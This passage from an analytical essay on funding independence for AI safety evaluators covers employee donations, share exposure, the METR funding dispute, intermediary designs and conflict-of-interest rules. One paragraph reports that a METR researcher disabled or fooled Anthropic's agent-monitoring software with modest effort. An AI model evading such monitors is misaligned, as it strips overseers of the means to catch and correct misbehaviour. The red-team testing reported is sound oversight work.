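The section doesn't mention donations from employees. Whether they count as a financial interest depends on what that term means. Normally it means something that gains value when the company does well, such as shares or a loan. A charity that has spent an employee's donation has nothing more to gain from it, but one that hopes for another next year benefits if the company does well, because the size of the gift will probably depend on the share price. The revenue test doesn't resolve this either, because a reviewer that gets 90% of its income from Anthropic's staff and 10% from a foundation would not depend "entirely" on the company.

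In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post explaining the new policy, Karnofsky calls outside review potentially very valuable but "quite experimental". He also notes there, as Transformer reported, that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the likely reviewers. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, was therefore aware of the issue when the policy came out, and the policy does not resolve it.

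Anthropic tightened this wording in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This drops the word "entirely", but people can still disagree about whether depending on a company's employees means depending on the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who appoint some of the company's directors, can now settle such questions because, since April, it has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

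There is a reasonable case for accepting employees' donations. An engineer who gives $5,000 has no authority over METR's access and may want the company to face tougher scrutiny than its managers want. Employees understand the work better than most rich people do, and few other donors have as much money and care as much about the subject. METR is also less likely to offend two hundred small donors at once than to offend a single foundation.

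But those two hundred donors hold the same shares, so if the price halves, they will all have less to give. In that respect they resemble one large donor, even if they disagree about everything else. Senior employees pose a separate problem, because they might help decide whether the evaluator gets access next year. Transformer also quotes a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favour charities whose aims fit their own interests. That would be a selection effect, and one organisation could not prevent it by refusing donations, since the money would go to somebody else.

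Anthropic's promise to match employees' gifts makes it harder to separate the employees' money from the company's. A researcher who accepts money from individuals but not from the company would have to keep the employee's gift and return the match.

Even a complete ban has gaps. A former employee who still holds shares has the same financial interest as a current one. Gifts can also pass through pooled funds. Transformer expects Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, which both support METR, to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gives to a Longview fund and Longview's staff then pick METR, the employee has not directed the donation, so METR's rule probably permits it. The employee can't then punish METR for a finding, and may never know where the money went, but some of METR's budget would still depend on Anthropic's share price.

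### Indirect exposure

An organisation can estimate how much of its budget depends on a developer's shares through a funder:

Budget at risk = funder's share of the budget × share of the funder's assets in the developer × fall in the shares

Suppose a foundation supplies 40% of a research group's budget and keeps half its assets in one developer's shares. If those shares lose half their value, the foundation loses 25% of its assets. If it then cuts all its grants by 25%, the group loses 10% of its budget (25% of 40%).

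A recipient with several funders adds up the results for each. If money comes through a pooled fund, the recipient also multiplies by the donor's share of the fund. METR's old limit on employees' donations allowed them to supply just under half the budget. If they had done so and kept 80% of their wealth in their employers' shares, a 50% fall across the industry would have put nearly 20% of the budget at risk, twice as much as in the example.

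The formula assumes that a funder cuts grants in exact proportion to the fall in its assets. Many foundations would spread a loss over several years. Others would cut new grants much more sharply because they had already promised the rest of their money elsewhere, and a group whose grant was due for renewal could lose all 40%. The formula also assumes that the foundation's other assets hold their value. A crash in one developer's shares would probably hurt its rivals and chip suppliers too, and perhaps the group's own reserves, if it invests them as Epoch AI does. The formula also ignores gains. If the shares double, the foundation may double its grants, and a group that has planned to expand may be as attached to that prospect as to its existing budget.

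The largest omission is that the shares give the researchers a reason to soften a finding only if that finding could move the share price. Suppose a damning evaluation would knock 5% off the price. Then publishing it would put 40% × 50% × 5%, or 1%, of the group's budget at risk. If the foundation's staff ended their support because the evaluation annoyed them, the group would lose the whole 40%. A group like that should worry more about the foundation's opinion of its work than about the foundation's portfolio.

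Exposure is also hard to avoid completely, and an organisation that refused every funder with any would have very few left. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, a foundation that holds an ordinary index fund may come to own a little of it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences, another of METR's supporters, so its money may well have some exposure to Google DeepMind's parent company.

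### The dispute over METR's funding

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators such as METR the same access as an employee. Two days later Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock. He said that Dustin Moskovitz put the stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, where it makes up most of the portfolio. He also said that Good Ventures is the "overwhelming funder" of a network of organisations that includes METR. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, without checking whether it was true.

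The stake exists, and Protos traces the figures to Forbes, which reports that Moskovitz and Tuna transferred the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes had valued the stake at $500 million by November 2025 and later estimated it at up to 0.8% of the company. The $7.7 billion in Bass's post is 0.8% of $965 billion, investors' valuation of Anthropic in May 2026. He presents it as the value of the stake, but it is the most the stake could have been worth.

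The couple's stake could have been worth much less. Anthropic's valuation reached $380 billion in February 2026. If their shares were worth $500 million the previous November, and the company's valuation was no higher then, they owned at least 0.13% of it. A 0.13% stake would be worth about $1.3 billion at the May valuation. Bass dates the $500 million figure to early 2025, when a lower company valuation would imply a larger stake, so the date could change the estimate of the stake's value by several billion dollars.

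It is also unclear who holds the shares. Moskovitz replied that "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation", which sounds like Good Ventures, but he didn't name the legal entity. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't list Anthropic by name, because it groups private investments into general categories.

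Any estimate of how much of Good Ventures is Anthropic stock depends heavily on its assumptions. Dividing $7.7 billion by $10.1 billion gives 76%, but the first figure is a maximum from May 2026, the second is from an earlier date, and the two may not describe the same organisation.

| Assumption | Value of the stake | Good Ventures' assets | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another nonprofit holds the stake | Any | $10.1 billion | 0% |
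| Good Ventures holds it, but the filing predates the transfer | $7.7 billion | $17.8 billion | 43% |
| Good Ventures holds it, and the filing counts it at its May 2026 value | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion | 76% |
| Good Ventures holds it, at the November listing price set against the old filing | $12 billion | $10.1 billion | 119% |

The last row is impossible, but it is included because it applies the same method as the row above to a newer share price. Even the second and third rows assume that nothing else Good Ventures owns has changed in value. Only a filing that named the holding, or a statement from the couple, would settle the matter.

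Bass's post doesn't give the number missing from the formula for METR, which is the funder's share of its budget. METR's list of supporters names several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. Money from Good Ventures could still have come through the pooled funds on the list, run by Longview and by Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that advises donors, or through the "many others" the list leaves unnamed. There is also an older connection, since Open Philanthropy apparently recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team before becoming independent in 2023.

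Even if Bass is right about the portfolio, a 50% fall in Anthropic's shares would put 10% of METR's budget at risk only if Good Ventures supplied about 26% of that budget. If pooled funds supplied a fifth of METR's budget and Good Ventures supplied a quarter of the money in those funds, the same fall would put about 2% of the budget at risk. Both fractions are invented, because METR publishes no amounts.

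The same calculation for Epoch AI gives a larger result. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the donations that Epoch lists with amounts. If all of Coefficient's AI money came from Good Ventures, a 50% fall would put about 36% of those donations at risk on Bass's view of the portfolio, about 21% on the 43% assumption, and none if another nonprofit holds the shares. Epoch was not a target of the post, and its work is less sensitive than METR's. The calculation is possible because Epoch publishes amounts, which METR's list omits.

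Protos records no direct answer from METR to Bass. It quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which says that METR has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". The first statement answers the charge about the payroll, and Bass offers no evidence that Anthropic has paid METR. The second only states an aim. METR could better answer the charge of indirect exposure by publishing each large donor's share of its budget and asking the pooled funds how much of their money comes from Good Ventures.

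Bass also argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic. METR's conduct is some evidence against this. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR published that result, along with its judgement that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Bass could reply that publishing the result helped Anthropic, because he also claims that the company benefits from fear of AI. But if a reassuring report protects Anthropic's shares and an alarming one spreads useful fear, nothing METR could publish would count against his theory.

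Other critics make a case that doesn't depend on the shares. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because of personal ties, too few staff and access that Anthropic can revoke. Publishing every donation METR has received would not answer those objections.

### Choosing a policy by type of work

A research organisation can begin by listing the companies that its findings could help or hurt. It should then ask each large donor where the money comes from, and ask pooled funds for their main contributors. For each donor, it can estimate how much of its budget it could lose if those companies' shares fell, and how much it would lose if the donor stopped giving. It can compare both amounts with its reserves.

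Suppose a group has a $4 million budget, $1 million in reserves, and the 40% funder from the earlier example. A 50% fall in the shares would cost it $400,000 a year, which it could cover from reserves for two years. If the funder left, the group would lose $1.6 million a year and run out of reserves in under eight months unless it cut spending. The shares are a tolerable risk for this group. Its dependence on one funder is more urgent, and the funder selling all its shares would not reduce it.

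What the group should accept then depends on its work.

| Work | Developers' money | Employees' donations | Money from funders who hold developers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating named developers | None | None, including from former employees who still hold shares | Up to a published limit |
| Building benchmarks | Only with public terms and no advantage for the payer | A small share, with large donors named | Yes, with disclosure |
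| Methods that any developer could use | Up to an amount the group could afford to lose | Yes, with a cap | Yes, with disclosure |
| Policy research | None from companies the policy would affect | None from senior staff, with a cap on the rest | Yes, with disclosure |

Evaluators get the strictest terms because their work is the hardest to check. For funders that hold shares in AI companies, a limit makes more sense than a ban. The budget at risk, added up across all funders, should be less than the group's reserves could cover for a year. A developer that pays for a benchmark might see the questions early or influence which ones go in. Even a small contract makes this possible, so the terms matter more than the amount, and a cap on income wouldn't help. Technical researchers can accept looser terms because their work is easier to check. Policy research is also easier to check, but a company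 with money at stake in a law has an obvious reason to pay for research on it.

Many organisations do several of these things and should follow the strictest row that applies to them, because money for one project supports the others. If a developer pays for a group's monitoring work and the group moves its unrestricted money to evaluations, the developer is helping to pay for evaluations whatever the contract says.

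A small group may not be able to afford the policy in the row that applies to it. It can decline the most sensitive work until it can afford that policy, or it can take the developer's money for a fixed period and say publicly when it will stop. Either is better than adopting a strict policy and making unannounced exceptions.

### Signs that a policy exists only on paper

An outsider can partly judge a funding policy without seeing the organisation's accounts. A policy is suspect if it bans money nobody has offered, such as payments from developers to a group that no developer wants to hire, but doesn't cover money from employees and foundations. It is more convincing if the organisation can point to a donation it refused or returned, even without naming the donor.

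If a donor list has no amounts, readers can't tell a token gift from half the budget. If it leaves out donations below a threshold, as Epoch AI's does at $70,000, the organisation should also publish the total of those donations, because twenty gifts of $60,000 from one company's staff would add up to $1.2 million and not appear on the list. If an entry names only a donor-advised fund or a pooled fund, readers can't tell whose money it was.

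Someone also has to apply the rule. METR recommends that most donors give through every.org, a donation platform that passes gifts on in batches. Unless someone checks where the donors work, the ban on employees' money depends on employees reading and obeying it. That may be good enough for small gifts, but someone should ask a donor who gives $100,000 where they work.

Changes to the policy are worth watching too. METR made its rule stricter by replacing a cap on employees' donations with a ban. If an organisation loosened its policy shortly before a large gift arrived, or kept only the newest version online, outsiders would have good reason to think it had written the policy to fit the money.

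## Putting an intermediary between payer and researcher

Structural separation is an arrangement in which funders cannot choose, direct or punish the researchers who receive their money. It is meant to make money safer to accept, which a policy of turning away some donations cannot do. It usually requires an intermediary that takes money from funders and decides independently who receives it.

Many organizations pass money along without meeting that definition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends recipients, but the donors make the decision. If the donors to a pooled fund vote on its grants, they still choose the researchers. A company that hires a consultancy to run its grants can replace the consultancy whenever the company dislikes the results.

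### What the founders have to decide

If a payer can appoint and dismiss the intermediary's board, it can influence every grant without commenting on any of them. Payers often have to appoint the first directors because nobody else is there to do it, so who chooses their successors matters more. A board that elects its own successors is harder for payers to control, though it may become insular.

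An independent board won't help much if it lets staff on loan from a developer pick the grantees. Whoever picks the grantees also shouldn't review their work, since people who chose a project have an interest in its success.

The intermediary should set a researcher's payment before anyone knows the results. It should also control renewals, because an evaluator paid a flat fee for this year's report still has a reason to soften its findings if it needs the same company to hire it again next year.

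A payer that can leave at will can still influence an intermediary's grants. Suppose an intermediary receives $10 million a year from one company and promises researchers $30 million over three years. If the company leaves after the first year, the intermediary owes $20 million that it doesn't have. Its staff will know this when they consider a grant that might annoy the company. Either a binding three-year commitment from the company or a $20 million reserve would solve the problem.

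Companies' contributions to an intermediary can be voluntary or compulsory. A compulsory levy stops a company from leaving in protest or letting its rivals pay for everyone. But it needs a law, and it gives the government a say over research that may concern its own policies.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence that separation changes what people report comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. A 1996 High Court order required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, often for less than it cost to take the measurements. In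 *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

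1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
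4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

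Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at their other plants, so better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

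The trial tested the parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still picked their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business despite the rechecks. If the fee didn't cover the tests, a randomly assigned auditor would still skip them. A higher fee without rechecks would leave room for bribes. Reported pollution jumped under the new system just when the bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

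Gujarat adopted part of the package. The regulator approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, which took until 2015. Its software now assigns auditors at random, and the plants pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), officials still hadn't introduced the on-site rechecks by 2019 and were reading the audit reports themselves instead. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, suggests that the regulator may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but changed nothing. We therefore can't tell from the trial how well the version now in use works, and governments seem to find checking the auditors' work the hardest part.

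Parts of this arrangement may not carry over to AI. Pollution is measured with a standard instrument against a legal limit, so a second reading can show that the first was false. Two competent AI evaluators might disagree about whether a developer could lose control of a model, and nobody could base their pay on who was closer to the truth.

Random rechecks would also be less likely to catch an AI evaluator, because it publishes far fewer reports. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms took part, and a team could audit up to fifteen plants. If each report had a 20% chance of being rechecked, a team that invented all fifteen would avoid any recheck less than 4% of the time. An AI evaluator that publishes three assessments a year would avoid one about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). For AI, someone would need to recheck most of the important assessments, and developers would have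 to give them access.

Pollution auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit. An evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models, and random reassignment would waste that knowledge. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish plants, and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of them in the year before the trial. Few AI evaluators report to anyone with comparable powers, so even an accurate report might not change a developer's behaviour the way the audits changed the plants' behaviour.

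Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The finding most relevant to AI is that the same audit firms, with the same skills, reported differently depending on who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

### Who controls the intermediary

Pollution research in the United States is a longer-running example. A 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a poor relationship, and the Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* calls the result "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to pay jointly for a single body, the Health Effects Institute, which opened in 1980.

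The institute gets its core money in balanced shares from the agency and the worldwide vehicle industry. The two payers want different things, and neither would tolerate for long an institute that the other controlled. An independent board governs it. A research committee chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate review committee, which has no part in choosing them, assesses the results. The first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, whose record made it hard to dismiss him as anyone's spokesman.

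The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s, when two large studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the data. The institute arranged for a new team to reanalyse both studies, and in 2000 it published results that broadly confirmed the original findings. The results were bad news for half of its funders, but they kept funding it. One episode can't prove that the institute never gives in to its funders, but it is better evidence of independence than a statement of principles.

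The Council for Tobacco Research had a similar structure on paper. US tobacco companies set it up in 1954, under an earlier name, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. They promised a respected scientist as director and an advisory board of scientists from outside the industry, which did review grant applications. But the companies were its only funders and controlled it. Their lawyers also ran separate "special projects", which they chose for their value in court and in public debate, and the board did not review these.

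Most of the council's ordinary grantees were honest scientists doing respectable work. When K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed researchers who held its grants in 1989, an overwhelming majority said that smoking causes serious disease. The companies didn't need them to deny this, because much of their research was on the basic biology of disease rather than cigarettes, and the companies could point to it as proof that they were still looking for answers. The companies agreed to close the council in their 1998 settlement with the states, and in 2006 a US federal court found that they had used it as part of a decades-long fraud.

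The two bodies differ more in whether funders could bypass them than in the quality of their scientists. A tobacco lawyer could commission a study without asking the advisory board, but a vehicle maker that wanted the Health Effects Institute to run a study that suited its interests would have to convince the institute's research committee, with the EPA watching.

A government intermediary can fail in the same way. In the 2010s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned a $100 million trial of whether one alcoholic drink a day protects the heart. Five drinks companies pledged about two-thirds of the money through a foundation that raises private funds for the NIH. The foundation was supposed to keep donors away from the science, but officials at the NIH's alcohol institute and the scientist who went on to lead the trial had met industry representatives to seek the money before the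 NIH invited applications.

A working group of NIH advisers reported in June 2018 that the officials had hidden some of these contacts from colleagues and had favoured that scientist's team. It also found that the trial was better suited to detecting heart benefits than harms such as cancer, which it was too small and too short to measure well. The NIH ended the trial that month, after enrolling about a hundred of a planned 7,800 people. The companies hadn't needed a seat on any committee, because the people meant to be kept separate from them had approached them. An outsider could have checked the foundation's rules and found nothing wrong.

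### Whether payers can leave

The Health Effects Institute's funding is voluntary, so in theory a company can stop paying after a finding it dislikes. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review for Congress by its audit office, counted 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers among the funders. If they had split the industry's half evenly, each would have supplied about 2% of the budget. The largest companies presumably paid more, but losing one was still unlikely to close the institute. The EPA could do far more damage by leaving, and a jointly funded body is always exposed to a change of government.

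Licensed gambling operators in Britain had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment, but they decided how much. Some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to the charity GambleAware, which then commissioned work from others. The charity eventually had independent trustees, but critics argued that it could never be fully independent of an industry whose members could reduce their donations each year. Some academics refused its money for that reason.

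In April 2025 the UK government replaced these donations with a statutory levy. Operators now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, regardless of what the research finds. Most online gambling is charged the highest rate. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money. A fifth goes to research through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, and the rest pays for prevention and treatment.

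Under the levy, the companies can no longer withdraw or choose the intermediary, but they still have an interest in how ministers set the rate and can lobby over it. The levy hasn't been in force long enough to show whether research on gambling has changed. Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy in 2005, but they took twenty years to use it.

### The arrangements in AI

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. That October they announced the forum's AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropists including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund pays outside researchers to develop tests and safeguards for advanced models.

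The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that had run similar programmes, administered the fund at first. An advisory committee brought together outside experts, company experts and people who knew grantmaking. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum took over the administration. The body that now runs the fund therefore belongs to the companies whose products the grantees study. The philanthropists' money provides some balance, but the philanthropists don't have the EPA's opposing interest or its power to regulate.

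This makes the fund a poor source of money for evaluating its own members, though its grants can still do good. A better test for biological risks is useful whoever chose to fund it, and company experts may know which tests are missing. An outsider could look for grants that led to criticism of a named member's practices and see whether those researchers received money again.

The Alignment Project has a stronger design. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its partners include foundations, agencies of other governments, Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, which supplies computing. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft also joined, bringing the total to about £27 million. OpenAI said its money would fund more of the projects the institute had already vetted and would not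 affect how the institute selected them.

That timing helps because a donor that pays for projects on an existing list can't shape that list, although the institute's staff may still think about donors when they write the next one. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total, so the project could continue on a smaller scale without it. However, the developers' contributions are voluntary, and the institute depends on the same companies for early access to their models. The UK government also wants them to invest in the country, so a developer with a complaint might raise it with a minister instead of the institute's reviewers.

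Of the three arrangements, Anthropic's contract with the consultancy Accenture separates payer from researcher the least. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The size of Anthropic's fee to Accenture isn't public and can't be inferred from these investments.

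Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes it as saying that in the long run "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the company had already proposed this in June, in its Advanced AI Framework. The contract isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

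On the same day, more than a hundred AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out the minimum conditions for embedded evaluators to be independent. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and nobody should pay the evaluators according to what they find. Accenture appears to meet the condition on ownership, but outsiders can't tell whether it meets the one on payment because they can't read the contract.

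It has an obvious problem with the condition on other business. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's model. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has since said that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture might pass that test, since even a fee of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the people selling Claude to Accenture's clients would hardly welcome a damning report from their colleagues at Faculty.

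Credit ratings provide some evidence on this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake with them.

Accenture also works with Anthropic's rivals. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A consultancy that sells every developer's models has less reason to protect any one of them. It also has a reputation to protect with its clients, who need to know if a model is unsafe. Both arguments in Accenture's defence have some merit, but a firm that does business with all the developers may also have a reason to go easy on all of them.

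Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. American national banks pay for their own examination through compulsory fees to a federal regulator, but the regulator employs the examiners, decides where to send them and sets the fees. Anthropic, by contrast, chose its evaluator and negotiated the terms itself. According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, it was still working on those terms in October, and its evaluators at the lowest of three access levels need its approval to publish.

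Until a pooled fund exists, Anthropic could partly separate itself from the contract by placing several years of fees with an outside trustee, who would pay Faculty on a fixed schedule and decide whether to renew the contract. Anthropic could also set a date by which it will either move to pooled funding or explain publicly why it hasn't.

### Objections

Paying researchers through an intermediary costs more than paying them directly. In Gujarat, the fee from the central pool was almost twice what plants had been paying, not including the cost of the rechecks. Administration may also take up a large share of a small fund. For example, five staff at $200,000 each would use a tenth of a $10 million fund. But the old price in Gujarat was low partly because auditors weren't doing all the work, so much of the saving wasn't real. Several developers could also share the cost of one intermediary.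 A 0.1% levy on a developer with annual sales of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of evaluation and its administration.

Someone still has to set up the intermediary and give it a steady income. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

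A more serious objection is that intermediaries are slow to build. The Health Effects Institute was founded three years after the law that prompted it, Gujarat's reform took three years from approval to use, and the gambling levy took two decades. Developers release new models every few months. If the choice is between Accenture this year and an ideal body in 2030, Anthropic is right to start with Accenture. But most of the delay comes from creating an intermediary. A body that already held the money and a list of qualified evaluators could assign an evaluator within days. Until such a body exists, direct payment is easier to defend if the payer is visibly helping to build it.

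An intermediary may also choose badly because it knows less than the payer. A developer knows which of its safeguards are new and untested, but a panel of professors without that knowledge might fund a topic that mattered two years ago. Random assignment of evaluators could send specialists in biological weapons to examine a hacking risk. The Health Effects Institute addresses this problem by consulting its sponsors about its research plans but letting its committee choose the studies. An AI fund could let developers publish suggestions, so that outsiders could compare them with the grants. It could also draw evaluators at random from those qualified for the job, even if only three or four were qualified.

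Separation also gives the intermediary power, and someone may capture the intermediary to use it. The alcohol trial shows how officials can come to share a sponsor's aims. Payers can also look for a more lenient intermediary. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed its legal status to move to a federal regulator with a gentler reputation. Its fees were compulsory under both regulators, but it had gained some choice over which one received them. Even an intermediary with no link to industry can create its own selection effect.

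No design rules out capture, but some make it easier to detect. An intermediary can publish its contacts with payers, including those before a call for proposals opens, and limit how long people serve on its panels. Two or three intermediaries with separate panels would let a rejected researcher try another, provided that researchers apply to the intermediaries and developers can't choose which intermediary evaluates them.

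An AI developer that pays into a perfectly designed fund can still decide who may examine its models, whereas Gujarat's plants had to admit the auditor they were assigned. Random assignment of AI evaluators would therefore work only if developers promised to admit whoever they were assigned, or a law required them to.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who controls the body in the middle | Who picks the researchers | Pay fixed before results | Can a payer leave? | Contributions |
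|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Research team, with the regulator | Random draw | Yes, plus a bonus for accuracy in year two | Plants didn't pay | Research grants |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Regulator | Random draw by software | Yes | No | Compulsory |
| Health Effects Institute | Independent board | Research committee | Yes | Yes, but payers have opposing interests | Voluntary |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies | Scientific board, but lawyers for special projects | For ordinary grants | Yes | Voluntary |
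| NIH alcohol trial | Government | NIH, after officials favoured one team | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| UK gambling levy | Government | National research funder | Yes | No | Compulsory |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers' industry body | The Forum, with advisers | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| Alignment Project | Government | AI Security Institute, with outside experts | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Nobody | Anthropic | Terms not public | Terms not public | Voluntary |

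Almost every row has a "yes" for fixed pay, including the rows for the two worst failures. Fixing the fee is the easiest concession for a payer to make, and it achieves little if the payer also controls the choice of researcher. The columns on control and selection distinguish the Health Effects Institute from the tobacco council much better. The alcohol trial shows the risk of relying on the table alone, because the trial's formal design was respectable.

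For evaluations of a named developer, the best of these designs would combine a compulsory or long-term contribution, a board that developers don't control, and rechecks of important findings. Technical research can manage with fewer safeguards, and something like the Alignment Project would probably be enough.

An intermediary may be separate only in name if:

- the payers can replace its board or its administrator without giving a public reason
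- a second stream of money reaches researchers without going through the normal panel
- the eventual grantee helped to raise the money or discussed the project with the payer before applications opened
- one payer supplies most of the budget and renews it every year
- nobody outside can see who applied, who sat on the panel or how the panel scored the winners
- after several years, the grants have covered many subjects but hardly ever the payers' own products

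Any one of these may have an innocent explanation. A young fund often has a single large payer, and applicants may have good reasons to keep their names private. The second stream of money is the hardest to excuse, because an independent panel serves little purpose if payers can bypass it.

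## Finding and handling conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as shares or a family tie, that could sway a judgement other people expect to be impartial. The conflict exists even if the person judges fairly, so pointing one out is not an accusation. Conflicts can arise when grantmakers choose among applicants and when evaluators assess a company. An independent board can stop a payer from choosing the researchers, but its own members may have conflicts, for example if one is married to an applicant.

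The same procedure works for both. An organisation lists its people's interests, then judges how large each one is and how directly it bears on the decision. It can then remove the interest, take the person off the decision (recusal), have somebody independent check their work, or disclose the interest and carry on. Experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice worse, though it is tempting because it takes almost no effort.

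### Listing interests

An organisation should list its staff's potential conflicts of interest before it considers a particular project, because someone who already likes the project will find reasons why a friendship doesn't count. Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict of interest policy before it became Coefficient Giving. The policy requires each grant investigator to keep a list of family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, mentees and anyone who supports the investigator financially, wherever they might overlap with the investigator's grants, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team identifies the "material conflicts" and sets a remedy for each. Investigators are not penalised for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose can count as a performance issue.

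The US federal rule for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, is a more exact model for financial interests. Researchers must tell their university or institute about any interest above $5,000 in a listed company, counting shares and the past year's payments together. They must also disclose any shares in an unlisted company. The interests of spouses and dependent children count too. Researchers report every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest. MIT (2017) specified that equity includes stock options, warrants and other contingent claims. AI organisations need a definition that wide because developers pay their staff partly in equity.

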